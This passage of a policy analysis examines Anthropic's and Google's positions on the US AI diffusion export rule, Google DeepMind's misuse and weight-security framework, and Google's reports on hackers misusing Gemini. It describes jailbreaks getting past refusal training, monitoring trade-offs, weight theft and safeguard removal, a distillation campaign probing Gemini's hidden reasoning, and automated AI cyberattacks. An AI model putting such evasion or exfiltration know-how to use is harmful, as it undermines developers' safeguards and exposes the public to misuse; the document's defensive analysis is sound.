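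Anthropic expected the gap to widen because the power of AI chips had doubled about every two years. By 2027, a country that could buy only older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model. That figure is about right for a country limited to chips from 2020, since doubling every two years for seven years multiplies a chip's power by about 11.

The last step in the argument is that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". The comment gives no argument for this, though much depends on it. Anthropic's later paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), offers some reasons. A government could put a new capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, into military use within weeks, and a country with better models could use them to speed up its research on the next ones. But Anthropic also wrote there that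 the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive advantage for whoever comes first.

The case for urgency depends heavily on when powerful AI is forecast to arrive. If it arrives in 2027, the rule's caps cover the years that matter, and China has little time to replace American chips with its own. Limits on chips in 2025 matter much less if it arrives in 2035, because China has a decade to make that replacement.

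This argument is for keeping chips out of China, but the diffusion rule left the existing controls on China as they were and mainly added limits on other countries. Anthropic justified those limits as a way to curb smuggling. It wrote that Chinese firms kept setting up shell companies in third countries to buy controlled chips, and that a worldwide licence requirement would make this harder. Its case for this particular rule therefore depends on how many chips reached China that way and how many of them the rule would have stopped.

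### Keeping data centres in America

Anthropic's other main concern, separate from smuggling, was that AI data centres would move abroad. The United States had already lost most of its production of chips, solar panels and batteries, industries it once led. Some governments were offering American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build on their territory. Anthropic warned that within three to five years the United States might rely on foreign data centres to run its models and perhaps even to train them.

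The diffusion rule was supposed to keep large foreign computing sites from replacing American ones. It required American companies with universal validated status to keep half of their computing power at home, and it capped what other countries could import. Anthropic argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build both at home and abroad in the near term, so large sites abroad would replace American ones. It also said that under the rule, foreign governments that wanted large amounts of computing power would have to invest in the United States. This overstated the rule's effect, since national validated status would have allowed very large sites in Tier 2 countries.

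Whether the 50% requirement would have moved construction to the United States depends on whether companies are short of chips or American electricity. If a company can get only 100,000 new chips and has enough electricity everywhere, the requirement may move some of those chips from a foreign site to an American one. But if American electricity is scarce, a company already at the 50% limit has to slow its construction abroad too, and the United States gains nothing from the delay.

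Anthropic evidently expected a power shortage too. According to Meyer, it asked the government in March for 50 gigawatts of additional American power by 2027, solely for AI. In its comment on the rule, Anthropic did not consider what effect the 50% requirement would have if that power came late.

### The objection to a pause

The Trump administration was considering changes to the rule when Anthropic wrote. Anthropic asked it to make any changes while the rule was in force, without moving the deadline, because a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips.

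Anthropic drew its evidence from earlier controls. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the US government restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American limits. They had received about a million in 2024. China had also bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment in 2023 ahead of new restrictions, including $3.2 billion of Dutch machines in eight months, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

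These cases show that Chinese companies buy early when they expect a ban, but the companies could still buy those goods legally. By 2025 they were already barred from buying the most powerful American AI chips. To stockpile those chips before 15 May, they would have had to use intermediaries in third countries, which is slower and riskier than ordering from Nvidia. Anthropic wrote that "aggressive stockpiling" was already under way but gave no figures for the chips that the diffusion rule would newly have restricted. A pause probably did carry some risk of stockpiling, but the H20 orders are a poor guide to how much.

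### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic had already sent all three of its recommendations to the White House in March, as Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* reported. It had also asked then for controls on the H20, a chip that was weaker than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which newer training methods need a lot of. The government restricted the H20 in April, and Anthropic applauded the decision in its comment.

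The first recommendation would have loosened the rule for some countries and tightened it for others. Tier 2 countries with secure data centres and good control over technology could move to another tier and receive more chips, for example by signing agreements with Washington against smuggling. For countries with a high risk of smuggling, an agreement would become a condition for hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Such a country would have to

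- align its export controls with American ones;
- act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of its chips;
- stop its own companies from working with the Chinese military.

The rule already let a government double its country's cap by giving assurances. Anthropic's proposed requirement for high-risk countries was more of a change, and it could have affected Google. A company with universal status did not need the host country's government to sign anything under the rule, but Anthropic's proposal would have made a large site in a high-risk country depend on a treaty-like agreement that the company could not negotiate itself.

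Second, Anthropic wanted to lower the limit on small orders without a licence from 1,700 H100s, which cost about $40 million. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary for the public, warned that smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit. The limit applied to each buyer's total purchases for the year, so one buyer could not have done this legally. But a smuggler with 30 shell companies could have collected 51,000 H100s, more than a country's cap, for about $1.2 billion. With a limit of 500, collecting that many would have taken 102 companies.

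Anthropic wanted the End-User Review Committee, the group of government departments that decides on validated end users, to weigh the smuggling risk against the needs of ordinary customers, and did not propose a number itself. It also described these orders as going ahead "without review", which is true of licensing but omits the notices and certificates that the rule required. A network of shell companies would have left records, although BIS would have needed enough staff to check them.

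Third, Anthropic recommended more money for BIS to enforce the rules, analyse data and monitor shipments, but again gave no figure.

Outside this list, Anthropic recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It did not say which weights, or whether the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was appropriate. The recommendation is still significant because such a control would apply to Anthropic's own Claude models, whose weights it does not publish.

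### A rival state or a lone attacker

Nearly all of Anthropic's case concerned the threat from a rival government. Anthropic wanted to ensure that "America's rivals" could not weaponise AI, and it mentioned China throughout. It discussed misuse by individuals or small groups only briefly, in a passage on the risks of powerful AI. There the company reported that in its tests for biological weapons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, gave better advice on key steps than earlier models and made fewer mistakes in critical tasks. In a footnote, it added that the model still made several critical errors, which limited how much it could help anyone.

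The two threats call for different measures. A government that wants to develop its own leading models needs tens of thousands of advanced chips for months, and an export rule can make those chips hard to get. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack only needs access to an existing model, for instance through an ordinary account. Anthropic's argument about computing power therefore applies much better to China than to a terrorist group.

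In 2026 Anthropic connected the two. *2028* said that Chinese developers often publish the weights of their models, and that anyone can then remove the safeguards and use the models for attacks. It cited a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which used a common technique for getting around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If China has fewer chips, its developers may have weaker models to publish, so chip controls could also reduce misuse indirectly. But this was a secondary point in the paper, which dealt mainly with repression, military power and the Chinese government's influence abroad.

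### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered within days, focusing on Anthropic's claims that smugglers had hidden processors in false pregnancy bellies and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson called these stories "tall tales" and found it absurd that anyone would smuggle large, heavy and sensitive electronics this way. The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" and said that China had half of the world's AI researchers.

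Both stories had a basis in fact. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* cited photographs of the smugglers' hauls. But the woman with the false belly was carrying Intel processors, as the headline in Anthropic's own footnote showed. Those are ordinary computer chips, so the case has no bearing on the market for AI chips. The larger cases in Anthropic's comment were more relevant, including one in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. Nvidia did not address them in its statement.

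Anthropic stood by its submission. Its spokesperson told *Fortune* that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and said smuggling and the use of shell companies were well documented. The spokesperson did not respond to the charge that Anthropic wanted regulators to hold back its competitors.

Nvidia had its own stake in the rule, which would have limited its sales in most of the world. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American chip companies were already losing the Chinese market. Without significant changes to the rule, he said, they would be "forced to similarly retreat from the rest of the world" and leave those markets to competitors such as Huawei.

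### Anthropic's own interests

Anthropic sells no chips and runs no global cloud, so the rule would have cost it less than Nvidia or Google. It might even have gained, because its comment described American developers as short of computing power, and American cloud companies could buy and rent out the chips that buyers in the Gulf could not import. The rule also aimed to hinder Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic. Anthropic's support later in 2025 for the GAIN AI Act, which would give American cloud companies priority, is consistent with the same commercial interest.

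The rule could also have hurt Anthropic, which sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its conditions for storing model weights in Tier 2 countries could have slowed service for Anthropic's customers there. Anthropic's later decision to stop serving Chinese-owned companies cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). That decision suggests Anthropic wasn't concerned only with sales, although the ban also keeps Claude away from Chinese competitors.

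Anthropic's relationship with Google complicates the picture further. Google supplies it with computing power, owns part of it and competes with it through the Gemini models. Google was already a shareholder when Anthropic sent its comment, and Anthropic had used Google's TPUs for several years. Most of the large deals came afterwards:

- **October 2025:** Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced a plan to use up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars.
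- **April 2026:** Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of further TPU capacity from 2027, nearly all of it in the United States.
- **April 2026:** Google committed up to $40 billion in new investment, $10 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, put Google's existing stake at about 14%, with a contractual limit of 15%.
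- **October 2026:** Anthropic published many of the contracts with its stock market filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets.
- **November 2026:** EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the stakes that the two companies would hold after the share offering, in shares that generally carry no vote.

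Anthropic supported the diffusion rule and Google opposed it, so these ties do not explain Anthropic's position. If Google tried to influence that position, it failed. Amazon, which Anthropic calls its main cloud provider, also had foreign data centres that the rule would have restricted.

Anthropic's need for chips is a more plausible motive, and that need has grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated from the same filing that the company had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so even a small change in chip prices could save or cost it billions. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about scarcity carefully, though they could still be correct.

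### Later statements on exports

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In testimony to Congress on 25 June, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) repeated the company's call for stronger chip controls and restrictions on certain model weights, and its warning that data centres might move overseas.

Amodei answered the accusation of self-interest in September 2025, after Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers. He said the company was asking for the same restrictions on chips that it had adopted for its own models, and added, "It's not some attempt to manipulate and order the chip market."

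In late 2025 Nvidia committed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, months after accusing it of manipulating regulators. The investment does not seem to have softened Anthropic's position. In January 2026 the US government was preparing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quoted Amodei comparing such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

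The *2028* paper followed on 14 May 2026. Anthropic argued that Chinese developers stayed close to American ones partly by smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and partly by distilling American models. It thought that stopping both could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To get there, it asked the government for

- tighter controls and larger enforcement budgets against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment;
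- measures to punish and deter distillation;
- continued promotion of American AI exports.

Anthropic no longer asked for caps on whole countries or a fixed American share of each company's computing power. Both had been central to the diffusion rule, which Anthropic had called essential a year earlier. Its new requests targeted Chinese companies more directly. Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security took up one of them in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

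ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter reply to the paper, compared Anthropic's beliefs about China to religious dogma and accused the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The criticism is partly unfair, because the paper addresses two common objections, that controls push China to build its own chips and that scarcity makes its developers more inventive, and gives reasons for rejecting both. The criticism is fairer as a description of the paper's tone, since Anthropic presents the future as a choice between an American victory and an authoritarian one.

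A month after the paper appeared, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), an order of 12 June suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company said it would have to switch the models off for every customer. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. The order went much further than the limits on holding model weights that Anthropic had asked for in 2025, because it restricted the use of the models.

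### How the requests compare with Google's

The table compares what the two companies asked for in March and April 2025.

| Subject | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The diffusion rule | Accepted its security goals but objected to the burden on American cloud companies | Keep it, enforce it on time and strengthen it |
| American data centres abroad | Legitimate access to foreign markets | Keep the limits on foreign sites; require agreements for large sites in high-risk countries |
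| Small orders from Tier 2 | No request | A limit below 1,700 H100s |
| Other governments | Closer cooperation, so that controls work abroad | Agreements on smuggling, remote access and the Chinese military |
| BIS | More resources, AI tools against smuggling, faster licences | More money for enforcement, analysis and monitoring |
| Model weights | No request | Restrictions on certain weights |
| Energy at home | More supply and easier permits for power lines | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 and easier permits for power lines |

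Anthropic and Google both wanted a stronger BIS, which they expected to catch more smugglers. Google also wanted it to issue licences faster, which matters to a company that ships chips to its own foreign sites. Extra money would not necessarily serve both aims, because BIS could hire more investigators and still take months over a licence, while faster licensing might mean less thorough checks on each application.

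Several of Anthropic's requests would have done Google little harm. A lower limit on small orders would have affected local buyers in Tier 2 countries, but Google could have used universal validated status instead. More chips for countries that signed agreements might have helped Google's customers there. Both companies could have supported a package of enforcement funding, agreements with other governments and faster approval for trusted operators.

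Google and Anthropic disagreed mainly about American companies' data centres abroad. Google wanted fewer obstacles to these centres, which it saw as a way to sell American services to foreign customers. Anthropic wanted to keep the limits because it thought the centres would take scarce chips that American sites needed. By May 2026 Anthropic was also asking the government to promote American AI abroad, because it feared that foreign customers would otherwise choose cheap Chinese data centres. Google had asked for help with exporting AI services fourteen months earlier.

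## Google DeepMind's concern with malicious users and stolen models

In April 2025, weeks after Google complained about the diffusion rule, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The paper focuses on systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues thought developers might plausibly build such systems by 2030.

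The paper identifies four areas of risk: misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system; misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing it; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper deals with the first two. Misuse is closest to the fears behind the diffusion rule.

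### Who counts as a malicious user

In the paper's definition, misuse occurs when a user intentionally asks, modifies or deploys an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The user could be a lone amateur, a criminal group or a government's hackers, in any country. But the definition leaves out a case that worried both BIS and Anthropic. If a Chinese company trains a model for the Chinese army, the army's use of it isn't misuse, because the developer intended it. It would be misuse if the army used Google's Gemini, or a stolen copy of it, to plan a cyberattack.

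Shah and colleagues expected AI to give malicious users expert knowledge of weapons, the equivalent of a large workforce and perhaps ways to avoid surveillance. Attackers would also need less help from other people. Police, laws and social norms currently prevent most deliberate, severe harm, but they would need time to adapt.

Among types of weapons, biological ones worried the researchers most because they are hard to defend against, contagion spreads the damage, and a model could guide an amateur through obtaining and using a dangerous pathogen. The researchers also feared models that could find unknown software flaws, carry out cyberattacks alone, or persuade many people at once through conversation. In April 2025 these dangers were mostly forecasts. Publicly known misuse was mostly things like deepfakes of politicians and scam calls, and early evidence suggested that existing models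 did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Strict safeguards are expensive and get in the way of legitimate users, so Google DeepMind wants to apply them only to models that need them. Its researchers first work out how an attacker could cause severe harm and what help the attacker would need. They then set a threshold at which a model would add significantly to what existing tools can do. The diffusion rule instead based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate without testing the model.

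Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so the researchers use substitutes. These include multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen, open questions that people grade, and computer tasks the model must complete alone. In some trials, they measure how much better people do at a difficult task with the model's help.

A low score is evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous only if the testers tried hard enough. Shah and colleagues cited a case in which researchers improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold by letting it use tools and reason step by step. They wanted testers to work on versions without safeguards and put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would. They also wanted developers to leave a safety margin, so that they have time to prepare before a model crosses the threshold.

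### How the defences work together

Google DeepMind combines several defences because it expects each of them to fail sometimes. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training has a shallow effect, and attackers have found many prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around it. Shah and colleagues doubted that training could ever make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be better, but researchers dispute whether any existing method actually does this.

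Monitoring is meant to catch attempts that get past this training. A small program that needs little computing power can check every conversation, sometimes by reading signals inside the model, and pass doubtful cases to a larger model or a person. The company can then end the conversation or switch the user to a weaker model. A stricter monitor stops more attackers but also flags more innocent questions.

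Access limits, which the paper models largely on banking, keep dangerous capabilities away from most users. A developer could ask for government identification and a statement of intended use, check customers against lists of known terrorists, and review their past questions. It could also watch for connections from sanctioned countries, though this might require banning VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A biologist who passed these checks might get a model that answers questions about pathogens, while the public would get one without that ability.

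The company has to keep the weights on its own machines, where these other defences work. Shah and colleagues wanted to give access only to employees who need it, and only while they need it. They also wanted other software to reach the weights through a narrow interface with protection against copying. Eventually, special hardware could keep the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them, although this makes training harder for engineers.

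A "red team" then acts as the attacker to test the defences. The team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may spend far more time attacking.

### What a thief gets with the weights

Most of these defences fail if a model is stolen. Google can't monitor conversations, check identities or block anyone on the thief's machines, and the thief can remove the safeguards with a little further training, as BIS feared. The remaining defences are outside the model, such as fixing software flaws in power stations before an attacker finds them.

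Stealing a model also saves the cost of training it. In a report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. At that price, a thief could generate about 750,000 words for $5. The thief would still need suitable chips, but far fewer than for training.

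Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in. Shah and colleagues thought it might be less dangerous than theft, because a model that refuses harmful questions gives the copier fewer harmful answers to train on.

### The Frontier Safety Framework and RAND's scale

Google DeepMind applies this approach through a set of rules for its own models. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Three of them concern misuse:

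- **Weapons:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.
- **Cyberattacks:** it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to have the same effect.
- **Manipulation:** it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, again adding expected harm on a severe scale.

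Two others concern AI research, because someone with a model that is good at improving AI could quickly develop all the other dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model that has reached any of these levels, the laboratory must prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Framework also recommends a security level for each capability level, based on RAND's scale. RAND had interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels by how strong an attacker each could probably stop. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals without committing to its lists of measures, and added an intermediate level.

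| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Models for which Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None, but it is the basis for 2+ |
| 2+ | Also insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing | Those at the three misuse levels |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Those that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
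| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Those that can replace any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

The measures become much more demanding at the higher levels. RAND's benchmarks have two independent layers of security at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. Level 4 also includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and RAND first lists FedRAMP High there, the standard that the diffusion rule would have imposed on data centres. Level 5 mostly keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND considered Level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for it.

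For misuse, Google DeepMind does not recommend security designed to stop foreign intelligence services. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it accepts that powerful states might want the model, but expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks higher security would hinder innovation too much. For manipulation, it expects harm to develop more slowly and society to have ways of resisting.

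The explanation for weapons holds only if the thief keeps the weights private. A foreign agency could steal the weights and then publish them, or lose them to someone else, which would give amateurs access to the model. BIS worried about this kind of irreversible spread. Google DeepMind agrees that a leak "could be highly damaging", but does not explain why a state's hackers are unlikely to cause one.

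Level 2+ is also hard to place on RAND's scale. It is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals, whom RAND assigns to Level 3. But the Framework does not mention measures to prevent one person from reaching the weights alone until Level 3, and those measures seem important against a dishonest employee.

Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations, but does not say what level it has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers had just about finished Level 2 and were moving towards Level 3. The speaker said no developer had stated this publicly.

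### How the security recommendations changed

The first version of the Framework dates from May 2024. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and already provided for protecting model weights, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policies.

On 4 February 2025, about five weeks before Google's submission on the diffusion rule, Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its safety policy. This version recommended a security level for each critical capability level, which Google DeepMind (2025) presented as a way to identify where it most needed to prevent the theft of weights. The laboratory thus made theft a more prominent part of its policy shortly before Google objected to the rule without mentioning the rule's control on weights.

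Google DeepMind released version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. The announcement emphasised sharper definitions of the capability levels and a more detailed account of how the company assesses risk (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 changed security more than version 3.0 did, raising the recommendation for all three misuse levels to 2+. It also added "tracked capability levels" for models that might cause significant but less than severe harm, including help with weapons.

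An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed both changes but criticised the new governance section as thin. It also objected that the Framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This matters because Google DeepMind can accept security below the recommended level for a model if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

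### Why one developer's security isn't enough

Google DeepMind believes its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them", and expects them to have limited value for society otherwise. Shah and colleagues made a similar point about defences against misuse in general, noting that an attacker who finds one company's model well protected can switch to a less secure one.

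If two companies have equally capable models, one with Level 4 security and the other with Level 2, a capable thief will take the second company's weights. The first company's stronger security protects its own trade secrets but makes the public hardly any safer.

The argument is weaker when one developer is ahead. If only Google has a model that can do something dangerous, a thief can't steal an equivalent elsewhere, so good security at Google protects everyone until a competitor catches up. The Framework treats extra security as less valuable when similar models with weaker protection are already public, which implies that it is more valuable when no such models are public.

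The argument can also give developers a reason to wait. If every developer accepted its competitors' security as good enough, as the Framework's exception allows, they could all keep their security at a low level. Google DeepMind calls most strongly for common action on models that could fully automate its AI research. It recommends Level 4 security for these models, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

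Governments could solve this problem by requiring the same security from all developers. The Framework doesn't call for such a law. Google came closer in its March 2025 submission by asking the Commerce Department to help develop security protocols for the most capable models.

### What Google has observed

Google also has evidence of how people try to misuse and copy its models. Its security researchers track hacking groups, including government-backed ones, and regularly report on how they use AI. In January 2025 they found such groups using Gemini to work more productively, but not gaining new capabilities. In a later summary, Google described malware that uses AI to rewrite its own code and avoid detection, and attackers who posed as students or researchers to get around Gemini's safeguards.

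The February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave details on particular groups in the last months of 2025:

- APT31, a group based in China, told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and had it analyse ways of attacking specific American targets.
- UNC795, also based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for break-ins, though Gemini refused its attempts to build forbidden tools.
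- UNC2970, which the North Korean government backs, researched defence companies, their technical jobs and their salaries. The group often poses as a recruiter.
- APT42, which the Iranian government backs, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to respond.

Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had linked to these groups and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini's safeguards. It had not yet seen any group achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. The groups misused Gemini by sending it questions, and none of these cases involved stolen weights.

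During 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on leading AI models by the government-backed groups it tracks. This is only weak evidence that none took place. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told RAND that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public.

Google saw frequent attempts to copy its models through distillation. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to make it reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. Google (2026) called such attempts a form of corporate espionage and attributed them to private companies and researchers around the world.

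Later reports were more alarming. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarised Google's September findings that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move from simple prompts to teams of autonomous AI agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that the hackers had used a system called exploit_agent. Such tools succeeded without human help, but they favoured speed over stealth and left obvious traces.

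These later reports show that the automated cyberattacks Shah and colleagues had described as a future risk were taking place within two years. The reports cover other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini, so they don't measure how well Google's own safeguards work.

### What the laboratory says about export controls

Neither the April 2025 paper's discussion of misuse nor version 3.1 of the Framework mentions export controls. The paper comes closest when it predicts that society will need time to build "proliferation controls", along with norms, laws and monitoring, but it doesn't explain what those controls would be. Its suggestion to watch for users in sanctioned countries concerns access to a model over the internet.

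This silence is not evidence that the researchers opposed the diffusion rule or disagreed with Google about it. Shah and colleagues covered only technical measures, though they called governance "equally if not more important" for a complete approach. The Framework covers only what Google does with its own models.

The Framework mentions computing power once in its reasoning about theft. Google DeepMind warns that an attacker who stole a model able to automate AI research could reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time, provided the attacker had "adequate computational resources". This danger depends on the attacker's supply of chips as well as the security of the weights. The Framework does not discuss how anyone might limit that supply.

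## Whether the rule would have prevented misuse and theft of models

BIS and Google DeepMind both wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious users and protect model weights from theft, yet Google objected to BIS's diffusion rule. Whether Google opposed something its laboratory needed depends on how much the rule would have reduced either risk.

Someone who wants a dangerous AI capability can steal a model's weights, use a model through an online service, train a new model, or download one that its developer has published. The rule dealt mainly with theft and training.

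| Route | What the rule would have changed | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights from a data centre | Security conditions for sites in Tier 2 countries; licences for sending weights abroad | Most weights stored in the United States and allied countries |
| Abuse of an online service | Very little: some duties for validated companies | Ordinary accounts |
| Training on exported or rented chips | Caps on chips; limits on renting them out to train the largest models | Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations |
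| Download of a published model | Nothing | All published models |

### Theft from a data centre

Thieves would not have applied for export licences, so the licence requirement for model weights could have reduced the risk of theft only by limiting the number of places that held them. Protection at those places would have depended on the security conditions for data centres.

Besides FedRAMP High and limits on outgoing data, these conditions included nine controls from the US government's general security catalogue, such as test break-ins at the building, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Operators also had to follow the National Security Agency's advice on running AI systems securely, install mechanisms to detect tampering, and have procedures to keep anyone from seizing the chips.

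Observers disagreed about how much of this would have been new to a company like Google. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described many of the requirements as routine for large Tier 1 cloud companies, which already had compliance systems, monitoring and security procedures, but Oracle's Glueck wrote that most commercial data centres did not meet FedRAMP High. Both could be right, because a company may run a certified cloud for the American government and an uncertified commercial site in Brazil. The rule would have made it bring the Brazilian site up to the government standard and pay an outside assessor to check it every year.

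The conditions specific to model weights were probably the rule's largest addition to ordinary cloud security, which keeps outsiders out and separates one customer's data from another's. The rule would also have made operators limit how fast a model could leak out through the connections they permitted. CSIS thought the limits on outgoing data and the narrow interfaces were the strictest of the rule's security requirements.

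The rule's conditions in some respects exceeded the Level 2+ security that Google DeepMind recommended against misuse, since FedRAMP High is one of RAND's benchmarks for Level 4. Meeting one benchmark does not bring a site to Level 4, but a company that met the rule's conditions would have had some of the protections that RAND reserves for sites facing leading state hackers.

The rule's main weakness was that its strongest protections for model weights did not cover most of the places where weights might be stolen. As an export rule, it did not govern how a company stored its weights inside the United States. A validated company could also keep controlled weights in any other Tier 1 country without meeting the special conditions for storage in Tier 2. CSIS cited figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity in the United States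 and more than three quarters in Tier 1 as a whole.

Shah and colleagues' point about attackers who switch to a less secure company also applies to one company's data centres. If Google had stored a model at a site in India that met the rule's standard and at a less secure site in Ohio, a capable thief would have targeted the Ohio copy. The rule would have kept new sites in Tier 2 from becoming the easiest targets as companies expanded abroad, but it would not have made existing sites harder to steal from.

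The rule also did little about insiders at the developers. American export rules usually treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. For model weights, BIS waived the licence requirement for permanent employees of Tier 1 companies, so Google would not have needed a licence for a Chinese or Indian engineer to work on Gemini in California. Without the waiver, American laboratories would have had trouble employing many of their researchers. But the waiver relied on vetting and insider-threat programmes to guard against dishonest employees, and the rule required these only at the sites it covered.

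The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, still considered this part of the rule worth keeping. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* called weight theft "a major potential 'compute shortcut' for adversaries". Limits on chips achieve less if a government can skip the training by stealing the finished model. Securing important models abroad was one of IAPS's three objectives for American policy. But IAPS wanted to replace the rule with a "strong, streamlined successor", and warned that overly broad or complex regulations could hold back legitimate trade and strain relations with allies.

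### Abuse of an online service

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately left online access open, writing that people around the world could continue to use even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces, on which it put "no new restrictions". It saw this as a way to share the benefits of AI without handing over the weights. BIS also told validated companies that it would restrict customers' use of models at their foreign sites only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

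Validated companies had to keep records of how customers used their systems and make sure that nobody used the exported chips for purposes such as weapons programmes, work for the armies and intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, and surveillance or censorship that violated human rights. BIS did not explain how a cloud company should recognise such uses among millions of requests. These duties would not have covered a user whose questions went to a data centre in Virginia, because no exported chip was involved.

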